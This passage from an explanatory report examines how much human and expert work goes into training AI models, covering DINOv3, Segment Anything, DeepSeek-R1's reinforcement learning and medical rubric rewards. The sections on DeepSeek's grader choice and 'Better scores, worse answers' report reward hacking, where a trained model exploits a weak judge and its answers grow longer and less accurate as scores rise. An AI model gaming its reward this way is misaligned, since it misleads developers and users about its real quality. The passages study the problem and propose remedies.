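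ImageNet's paid workers contributed to DINOv3 in a less obvious way. A tenth of its training used images from the competition's 1,000 categories. With 4,096 images per step and a million steps, the model trained on each of these about 320 times, and on the average Instagram picture perhaps twice. Training ignored the labels, but the workers had already checked that each picture was a good example of its category.

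Researchers also need some labels to find out whether a method that learns from unlabeled images works. To get the ImageNet scores in the table, Meta trained a simple classifier on DINOv3's output and ImageNet's labels, then tested it on other labeled images. The competition's organizers collected and labeled new pictures specifically for the test.

### Segment Anything and the return of paid annotation

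Meta went back to paying people for exact outlines of objects. Its first Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, outlines an object that a user clicks on. SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every match in a picture or video. Meta says on its page for *SAM 3.1* (2026) that the training data for this "doesn't exist at scale on the web". People post photographs with captions, but they don't outline the objects in them.

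Meta produced the data with a system it calls a data engine. One model proposes a phrase for an image, and another outlines each match. A checker then decides whether the outlines are good and whether any objects are missing. If any are missing, a person corrects the outlines by hand.

In the first phase, people did all the checking, covering 4.3 million pairs of images and phrases. Meta trained two versions of its language model, Llama 3.2, on their decisions to accept or reject, and these models took over much of the checking in the second phase. This roughly doubled the engine's rate of output and let people concentrate on the cases that SAM 3 got wrong. The second phase added 122 million pairs, and Meta retrained SAM 3 six times during it. A third phase covered more unusual subjects, and a fourth covered video. The AI checkers made annotation about five times faster for phrases naming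 things that weren't in the picture, but only 36% faster when the object was there.

Carion and colleagues then let the finished engine label images without any people, which produced 1.4 billion outlines, compared with 52 million from the mixed process. They tested both sets in shorter training runs, scoring models out of 100 on finding and outlining the right objects. A model trained only on existing public datasets scored 23.7. Adding the machine-only data raised this to 32.8, while adding the mixed data raised it to 45.5. With both, the score was 47.4. The machine-only data therefore added 9.1 points to the public datasets alone, but only 1.9 when the model also had the data that people had helped to check.

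Another experiment was more favorable to automation. The team kept all food and drink images out of the training of both SAM 3 and its AI checkers, then compared ways to teach the model about them. Machine-only labels were slightly worse than labels from the mixed process at first, but caught up as the team added more. Labels that the AI checkers had not reviewed were far worse. The checkers had learned from people's decisions about other kinds of images, and evidently much of that carried over to food and drink.

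It doesn't carry over to every subject. In some new ones, the model that looks for missing objects needed a modest number of new human labels. SAM 3 also has trouble with specialist terms such as "platelet" in medical images, though Meta says it adapts quickly when trained on a small number of annotated examples. SAM 3.1, the March 2026 update, speeds up video tracking but doesn't change this.

People also still make the test sets. For its most carefully labeled one, Meta had three people label each pair of image and phrase, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a room is "cozy" or whether a mirror includes its frame. SAM 3 reached 74% of the estimated human score on this set.

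### How well does Brooks's objection hold up?

Brooks was right that human work moved. People now design training objectives, balance image collections and check outlines. The best answer to him is that these kinds of work scale very differently. A crowd worker's vote covers one picture, while the DINO method, which Meta's researchers wrote once, runs on a billion pictures as easily as on a million. Other people can also use it in fields its designers knew little about, whereas built-in color constancy would help with little besides color. *HERO* (2026), for example, applied DINO, including Gram anchoring, to microscope images of tissue from cancer medicine.

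On this view, the important measure is how much extra human work the next improvement needs, and for image models that fell. This fits Sutton's claim, which is about methods that can use growing computation. He never said that such methods would design themselves. Brooks's example of convolution is also partly out of date, because DINOv3 is a transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge about images than a convolutional network. Siméoni and colleagues note, however, that image transformers at first needed either hundreds of millions of labeled images or a lot of careful engineering to do well.

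This answer doesn't settle Brooks's complaint about cost, because computing time, which isn't cheap, replaced much of the labeling. But he overestimated how exclusive it would become, at least for specialist models. *HERO* took about ten days on 32 Nvidia A100 chips, which a well-funded university group could probably afford.

A commenter on Brooks's post proposed a compromise in which people build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not correct ones. The idea that two pieces of a photograph belong together mostly meets this standard, but the criterion that tied the tenant's memo to clause 14 does not.

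### Could expert data take the same path?

The text used to pretrain language models is already a counterpart to web captions and unlabeled photographs. Developers pay experts for professional work paired with a reliable judgment of its quality, which is rarer. No web-sized collection of such graded work is known. Banks keep their merger models private, and a boss's criticism of a draft usually stays in an email or a meeting. Court filings and rulings are often public, but a ruling shows which side won, and a side with a good brief can still lose because its case is weak. CLIP could learn from captions that were often vague or wrong because it had 400 million of them, and it's unclear whether any profession produces enough public verdicts to make up for such noise.

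DINO's approach has a different limitation here. A model can learn a good deal about legal writing by predicting one half of a memo from the other, much as DINO learns from pieces of the same photograph. But the halves of a bad memo also belong together, so this training doesn't teach the model to judge whether the advice is sound.

Segment Anything's data engine is a more realistic model. Experts would judge a large number of attempts, their decisions would train a grading model, and the experts would then handle the cases it couldn't grade reliably. The saving would depend on how well the grader's judgment carries over to new fields. If a grader trained on banking and tax work can assess an insurance contract, as Meta's checkers could assess food, developers will need fewer experts for each new field. If every specialty has cases like platelets, where judgment learned elsewhere doesn't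 carry over, developers will have to keep hiring experts, though perhaps for smaller jobs.

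## Mathematics with checkable answers: DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero

Mathematics, unlike law and banking, has something close to a large public supply of graded work. Contest organizers publish problems with their final answers, and a simple program can check whether a model's answer matches. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that learned from such checks without any demonstrations of how to reason. It also released R1, which learned from some demonstrations and went through several more rounds of training. DeepSeek published test scores for each round, so comparing the two models shows fairly clearly what the demonstrations improved.

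### How a program grades the answer

One problem in R1's training data concerns positive numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that add up to 17. For each $n$, $S_n$ is the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}.$$

The task is to find the only $n$ that makes $S_n$ a whole number. A student can use calculus, or can treat each term as the hypotenuse of a right triangle and line the triangles up. Both methods give $S_n=\sqrt{n^4+289}$ and the answer 12, which is all the grader needs.

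*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on math problems with checkable answers. A short prompt told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for using the tags properly, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.

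This grader does almost as well as the rule for checkmate on the test suggested for the legal memo. As long as the reference answer is right, an attempt can't lose the point for using a better method than the person who set the problem. However, a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer earns full marks. DeepSeek accepted this because it had found that models learn to exploit a judging model during long training runs, a form of reward hacking.

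### Comparing attempts at the same problem

DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem, as in the merger-model example, and turns the comparison into a number. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets an "advantage" of

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem, but eight make the arithmetic easier. Suppose two of the eight are correct, and leave the reward for tags aside:

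1. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the mean is 0.25.
2. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{(2\times0.75^2+6\times0.25^2)/8}\approx0.433$.
3. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433\approx1.73$.
4. Each wrong attempt gets $(0-0.25)/0.433\approx-0.58$.

The further an attempt's advantage is from zero, the more training changes that attempt's probability. The algorithm limits the size of each change and adds a small penalty to keep the model from drifting far from a recent copy of itself. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

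With other numbers of correct attempts, the advantages are:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect. When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero for every attempt. The bottom is zero too, but programs usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. The advantage is then zero, so the group gives no training signal. If all eight answers are wrong but only some attempts use the tags correctly, the model can still learn to use the tags, but it learns no mathematics.

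### Matching problems to the model

A very hard problem can have the same effect as an impossible one. If a model has a 2% chance of solving it, a group of 16 attempts will include a success only about 28% of the time. With 64 attempts the chance is 73%, and with 128 it is 92%. More attempts therefore make harder problems usable, but they also take more computing.

This fits what people in the industry told Barber and Denain. Besides the minimum pass rate of 2% or 3%, they mentioned a looser standard of one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One person suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because progress on the easier ones can bring the 0% tasks within reach. The same person suggested dropping a task at a pass rate of around 70%. The formula alone doesn't explain that upper limit, since nearly every group of 16 would still include a failure. Presumably the model has less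 left to learn from such a task, and the computing power is more useful on other tasks. A pass rate of 0% may also mean that the task is impossible, so a developer may want a second person to solve it without seeing the answer.

Even a small set of suitable problems can take a lot of work to find. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, report that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs to train Qwen 3's reasoning with RL. These had to be new to that stage of training, cover many topics, and be as hard as possible while the model could still solve them. Checking this takes many trial attempts, which use a lot of computing. Patel and AJ add that AI developers also recruit people with PhDs in science and mathematics to write questions that are hard enough.

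In self-play, the opponent improves along with the program, but contest problems don't get harder. R1-Zero soon reached 90% to 95% on the easier problems in MATH, a collection with five levels of difficulty. At a pass rate of 95%, about 44% of groups of 16 answers to the same problem would be entirely correct, leaving the model nothing to learn from them. To continue training, a developer needs harder problems, written by people or, as a later section describes, proposed by models.

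### R1-Zero: no demonstrations of reasoning

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. Training took 10,400 updates, each based on 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

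The model's answers became much longer during training. It began to check its work, go back and try other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Post-training included no examples of this behavior, but it led to more correct answers, so training made it more likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer report by the same authors, puts the cost of the run at $202,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That is about four cents per attempt, including the grading and the updates but not salaries or the pretraining of V3-Base.

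DeepSeek had also tried more elaborate methods. One was to grade each step of a solution, which requires someone to define what a step is and judge whether it's correct. People can't easily do this for millions of attempts, and using a model as the judge can lead to reward hacking. Another was a search inspired by AlphaGo. There are vastly more ways to continue a text than legal moves in a chess position, and DeepSeek couldn't train a network to evaluate partial solutions well enough. The method that worked used less human knowledge about reasoning than step grading, as Sutton would have expected, but it also dropped the search that he recommends.

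### R1: what the demonstrations fixed

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and at following instructions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, in four stages:

1. R1-Zero produced several solutions to each of several thousand problems, and a program kept the correct, readable ones. Annotators rewrote some in a more natural style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained V3-Base to imitate them. The new model, Dev1, followed instructions much better but was worse at mathematics, which DeepSeek blames on the small number of examples.
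2. RL on checkable problems brought back most of the lost mathematical skill in Dev2. An extra reward for keeping to one language reduced the mixing, at a slight cost in coding performance when DeepSeek tested it on a smaller model.
3. The model from this stage generated solutions to many more problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual answers and other work, many of them reused from an earlier model, and trained V3-Base on the whole set. The result, Dev3, was better at writing and at editing code.
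4. A last round of RL combined checkable problems with general requests, which other models scored for helpfulness and safety. This produced R1 and mostly improved the answers to general requests.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (% correct) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 (% correct) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
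| Graduate-level science, GPQA Diamond (% correct) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Competitive programming, Codeforces (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Following instructions, IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| General requests, AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, %) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on the 2024 AIME (79.8% against 79.2%). It also solved 75% of the 2025 contest, which took place too late for its problems to be in the training data. The average human participant solved about 41%.

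Human-styled demonstrations seem to have been unnecessary for contest mathematics. R1 finished only 1.9 points above R1-Zero on the AIME and 9.3 points below it on the Chinese olympiad. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, because R1-Zero's scores jumped late in training when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of its attempts, and R1's first RL run kept the shorter limit. The demonstrations mainly helped to make a model that people would want to use, which DeepSeek says was their main purpose.

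Models generated most of R1's demonstrations. People rewrote or checked thousands of them, while a model generated about 600,000 that passed an automatic check. Such demonstrations can be very useful for training other models. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after DeepSeek trained it to imitate the full set of 800,000 examples, compared with 47.0% when it was trained with a long RL run instead. Once one strong model exists, people no longer have to write most of the demonstrations.

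### The human work that remained

People had already written R1-Zero's training problems. *DeepSeek-R1* lists about 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and contests, along with 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by programs. Like Go players and people who caption photographs, contest organizers had done this work for their own reasons. If DeepSeek had paid $200 for each mathematics question, the low end of the usual price for a task, it would have spent $5.2 million. That is about 18 times the $294,000 that computing cost for both models after pretraining, although contest questions would probably be cheaper than the average task.

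DeepSeek also chose problems that its grader could check. It kept questions whose answer is a number, an expression or an equation, and left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The training therefore omitted much of what mathematicians do.

The largest human contribution was in the base model. V3-Base learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says this let the model propose plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones. This matters because, under the advantage formula, a model that never solved any problems would get an advantage of zero every time and could not start learning. V3-Base could already solve 15.6% of AIME problems.

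In early experiments, DeepSeek ran RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. It concluded that the base model has to be large enough for RL to work. But it also ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, and that model reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. Mathematical pretraining may therefore matter as much as size.

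DeepSeek ran this last experiment to answer a different objection, that R1-Zero might have picked up its reasoning style from OpenAI's models, whose answers appeared on some web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data. Qwen2-Math came out before o1, the first widely known reasoning model, so its training data couldn't have included o1's answers. This answers the objection well, but both base models had still learned from solutions that people wrote.

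This case favors the view that expert data and training environments are one more input that money buys. Guo and colleagues conclude that the key is hard questions, a reliable grader and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. Their results support this for contest problems, given a base model already trained on a great deal of human mathematics.

### Mathematics in late 2026

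Models have since solved much harder problems than those on the AIME. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for high-school students, which requires full proofs. By late 2026, the best models were also working on research-level problems. OpenAI trained o1 on checkable answers and presumably still uses the method, but it's unclear how much the method contributed to this progress.

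Programs can now check models' proofs as well, because models can write them in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. This removes much of the difficulty that led DeepSeek to leave out proofs, though someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

### Is checking this cheap elsewhere?

A mathematics problem, unusually, can state everything that matters and still have a one-line answer. Grading the Raytheon merger model took 167 criteria because no single figure could show that the workbook was sound. Where R1's developers had no reliable grader, as in writing, they went back to human annotation and limited RL to a few hundred steps. In one of their experiments, the score from a model that judged helpfulness kept rising while the trained model got worse at programming.

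Even when a program can check the work, the check may be slow. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, R1 scored 49.2% against 42.0% for V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model built on the same base. On the AIME, where checking is nearly instant, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 39.2%. Other differences in training may partly explain why R1's lead is larger on the AIME, but a slow grader makes millions of attempts much less practical.

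Cheap tasks may also be less useful. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but improve other abilities less than other tasks do, and another interviewee thought that demand for them "might be shrinking". These are only impressions, but R1-Zero's results give them some support. It scored 46.6% at following instructions, compared with 58.6% for its base model. A later section looks at tests of transfer. If the founder is right, a developer who wants an AI to build better financial models of mergers may still have to pay bankers, even if contest problems are plentiful and free.

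## Medical rubrics: turning doctors' judgment into a training signal

A good reply to a worried patient has to be correct, put urgent things first, ask for missing details and suit the reader, so it can't be checked against a one-line answer. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test in which doctors wrote a rubric of such qualities for each conversation and a language model grades replies against it. Researchers soon used similar rubrics for training, and some compared rubrics written by doctors with rubrics written by models.

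### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations between an AI model and a patient or health professional. Each ends with a message that the tested model must answer. The conversations cover seven themes, including emergencies, questions with missing details, and advice for places with different diseases and resources. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese medical test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

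A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and negative points are for harmful or mistaken content. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. If $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, the score is

$$\text{Score}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_{p_i>0} p_i}\right).$$

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example. They work for Synduct, a company that makes a medical assistant, and they were testing their own product. A user writes that a hemophilia patient has a large bleed in a joint. The patient has received the missing clotting factor, but blood pressure is still falling. Synduct's assistant recommended fluids and more clotting factor, and was marked as follows:

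| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, which counts as zero. If the assistant had opened by telling the user to call the intensive care team, it would have earned 10 points and avoided the penalty, for a score of 17/25, or 0.68. That one sentence probably should carry this much weight. The criterion about the dose is more debatable, because the right dose depends on the patient's weight and type of hemophilia, and the user gave neither.

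### How often do doctors agree?

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians' decisions. The model's macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights passes and fails equally, was 0.709. A perfect grader would score 1, and one that passed everything would score below 0.5. Agreement between the model and the physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement among the physicians.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these physicians' decisions. Physicians who applied the same criterion to the same answer disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict the doctors were explained only 2.4% of the variation in decisions, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance.

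Missing or ambiguous information in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5. Questions without a settled medical answer had no such effect. Better-written conversations would reduce disagreement only a little, because this factor explains about 3% of the variation. Doctors also disagree outside AI tests. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time.

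For training, this means that the reward for a borderline answer partly depends on luck. DeepSeek's mathematics grader didn't have this problem.

### From a rubric to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt to train a medical model on rubrics. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data. They collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers, and GPT-4o used each reference answer to write a rubric averaging 7.5 criteria. It labeled each criterion essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). An answer earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the error it describes.

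The basic reward is the weighted share of criteria met, as in Handshake's merger-model task. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria weighted 1.0 each, one important criterion weighted 0.7 and one optional criterion weighted 0.3. An answer that meets one essential criterion and the important one gets $(1.0+0.7)/3.0\approx0.57$.

Awarding points for avoided errors is useful in training. HealthBench gives zero to both the hemophilia answer and a useless answer, so a model would learn nothing from comparing the two. If the penalty became a pitfall worth 10 points, the hemophilia answer would get 7/35, or 0.20, and the useless one would still get zero.

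Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, using the GRPO algorithm with 16 answers per question. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, was the judge. They compared their method with three simpler ones:

- The judge gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10, without a rubric.
- The judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 after comparing the answer with the reference answer.
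- The judge applies the same list of general criteria, such as conciseness, to every question.

Rubrics written for each question beat the plain marks by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, a model trained on science rubrics gained up to 7%. The advantage over marks based on reference answers was small, and the general criteria did poorly because they missed what mattered in a particular question. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and chose an overall mark instead of using the weighted sum, which suggests that fixed weights are a rather crude way to combine criteria.

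### Training without doctors

A rubric written by a model can still depend on an expert. One of Gunjal and colleagues' questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous, so the reference answer is about 150 in the first four hours. The rubric, written by GPT-4o, includes the 150 from the reference answer as an essential criterion.

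To measure how much this help matters, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model in several ways on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which they had physicians' rubrics. They tested the results on 1,000 others:

| Training method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Marks from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Marks from 1 to 10, using a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0 |
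| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubrics, using a reference answer | 35.9 |

Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from reference answers; the 1.1-point difference may well be chance. Without the reference answers, model-written rubrics scored 3.9 points lower, but still 8.1 points above the plain marks, about two-thirds of the best method's advantage. In a separate comparison, rubrics GPT-4o wrote without reference answers scored 34.2, almost as high as physicians' rubrics.

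Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, but their results seem to support only the weaker claim that it helps, and a good answer may be enough without a list of criteria. Expert answers were least useful when the model simply imitated them, but the most useful rubrics were those a model wrote from reference answers.

*Compute as Teacher* (2025) also uses no human reference answers. A model combines several of its own attempts into one answer and writes a rubric from it. On HealthBench, these rubrics worked about as well as physicians' rubrics for two of the three models tested.

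Developers can also keep doctors involved but give them much less work. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with a pair of answers. Three physicians chose the better answer, and GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric to fit the majority's choice. One physician then suggested changes and another checked them, until both accepted the rubric. About 75% of the rubrics needed only one round.

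The 111 physicians worked a total of 632 hours at $24 an hour, or about five minutes and $2.16 per question. Each of Handshake's banking tasks took 57 hours. Chatbot questions are much simpler than merger models, but five minutes is still very little time for three votes and two reviews, so many of the reviews must have been quick.

The team then looked for recurring criteria and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 principles, sorted by features such as urgency and the reader's expertise. Under one principle, when a serious problem can't be settled without an examination, the answer should state this limit and avoid a definite diagnosis. For a new question, GPT-5.1 finds the relevant principles and turns them into a rubric, so no doctor has to look at the question.

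Lyu and colleagues used each kind of rubric to train a small Qwen model with 4 billion weights. HealthBench Hard consists of the 1,000 conversations that models find hardest, and the last column comes from a different medical test:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
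| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Written from the 119 principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

The physicians' revisions added 1.7 points on HealthBench Hard and 4.1 on HealthBench overall, but the safety score fell by 3.6. The drafts had already produced most of the gain, but they also relied on expert help, because GPT-5.1 was given the physicians' choice of the better answer. That choice probably mattered, since physicians agreed with the original users' preferences only 60% to 64% of the time.

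The principles are the result that best supports the view that expert data is one more input that money buys. Doctors helped write them once, and GPT-5.1 then applied them to thousands of questions that no doctor had graded. Similarly, in Meta's data engine, models trained on people's decisions about some images then checked others.

### Better scores, worse answers

All of these scores come from models that judge answers, and a model in training can learn to exploit its judge. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, also at Scale AI, trained a Qwen model on 12,519 medical questions with machine-written rubrics. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, in another. Three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions.

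With the weak judge, rewards kept rising long after the answers had stopped improving. Early in training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria the judge had begun to pass. By the end, they rejected 65%. The model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the checkers rejected only 15% to 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising to 0.316.

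The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They passed answers that met just part of a criterion, for example by giving only one of two required warnings. They gave credit for things the answer only implied. And they accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about one-seventh as many.

This casts some doubt on the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*, because Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to judge answers during training and to score their main results. Part of the 31% gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Their comparison of different rubrics is probably more reliable, since they used the same judge to train all of those models.

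Even a perfect judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions when they had the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07), but less concise (−2.91), less relevant (−1.10) and less accurate (−0.85).

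The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. It's much easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can be wrong or bloated. So the model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would prevent the problem.

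Hiring doctors to write the rubrics may only partly help. In HealthBench, whose rubrics doctors wrote, 76.1% of the weight also goes to what an answer includes. Yet when clinicians answered questions themselves in *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, their answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500.

Length can even change which model looks best. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, reports HealthBench Hard scores that correct for it:

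$$s_{\text{len}}=s-c(\ell-2000),$$

where $s$ is the original score on a scale from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters and $c$ is 0.0000784. Every 1,000 characters above 2,000 therefore cost about 7.8 points out of 100. KMed's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about 1,700. With the correction, KMed scores 25.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 41.2. Undoing the correction gives roughly 41.7 and 38.9, so KMed would have come out ahead.

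Researchers are trying several other remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria in each round of training, so that the model can't rely on a fixed checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to tell when to stop training. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. As the model learns what the rubric asks for, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. In their runs, the probabilities stopped converging at about the same time as the real improvement stopped, so a developer could spot the problem without paying for stronger judges.

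### Can a model write criteria for its own mistakes?

Brendan Foody runs Mercor, which sells expert-made training data. In the Sequoia Capital talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he argues that developers still need people to write rubrics. He says a model such as Anthropic's Fable can't reliably write criteria for its own mistakes. It might get half the criteria right, which he considers too noisy for training. He makes exceptions for mathematics, some coding and security work, and weaker models that learn from stronger ones. Foody has a financial interest in this claim, but some independent evidence supports it.

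*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers to questions about coding, science, safety and other general topics. For each pair, a model had to pick the answer that people preferred. Seven models were right 47% to 60% of the time with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% of the time with human-written rubrics. Guessing would give 50%. The gap was at least 22 points for every model, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and generating more rubrics did little to close it.

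In one example, a user asks what savings of 120,000 will grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric says the model should ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favors an answer that assumes 3%. The model that wrote the rubric overlooked the missing rate, as the answer did. Across the methods tested, model-written rubrics covered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, not far from Foody's "half."

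Model-written rubrics may have done so well in medical training partly because the answers were easier to rank. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately chosen misleading pairs, in which the worse answer was often longer, better formatted or more confident. A small model's answers to a medical question probably differ in more obvious ways, so even a mediocre rubric is often enough to identify the better one. But as Mahmoud and colleagues found, training on rubrics can itself produce long answers that look better than they are. Expert criteria may therefore matter more late in training, when the obvious mistakes are gone.

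Foody's claim that half-right criteria are useless for training looks too strong, at least for small models. Training with rubrics written without any reference answer took Gunjal and colleagues' model well past the plain marks. But in most of the medical experiments, a strong model wrote rubrics for a much weaker one, which is one of Foody's exceptions. The strongest evidence against his claim comes from *Compute as Teacher*, where models wrote their own rubrics, and from a run by Gunjal and colleagues in which a Qwen model with 7 billion weights wrote the rubrics for another of the same size. The model trained in that run scored 31.9, though GPT-4o-mini did the judging.

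Foody has leading models in mind, but none of these experiments trained one. A fair test would be to train one copy of a leading model on rubrics it wrote itself and another on rubrics written by doctors, then ask other doctors which copy gives better answers.

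## A simulated law firm: what a bespoke training environment contains

A HealthBench conversation contains everything the model needs in about a page. A junior lawyer usually has to find the facts first in a pile of contracts, surveys and emails, so a developer training a model for that job needs those documents too. Mercor, Brendan Foody's company, has published 33 simulated projects, which it calls worlds, in a test named APEX-Agents, and 12 of them are legal. Mercor sells similar worlds for training, and Foody has given enough figures about one training run to compare the cost of the experts with the cost of the computing.

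### Making one task

One published legal task concerns an accident involving a ship called the M/V Red Room. As Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* describes it, the agent has to calculate the maximum liability of two companies, Star Tankers International and Cooper/Jeffries Energy, under the US Oil Pollution Act. It then writes a memo on which of them faces more. It needs a summary of the claims, the law itself and a survey of the ship's hull and machinery. (The act limits liability partly by a ship's tonnage, which is presumably why the survey matters.)

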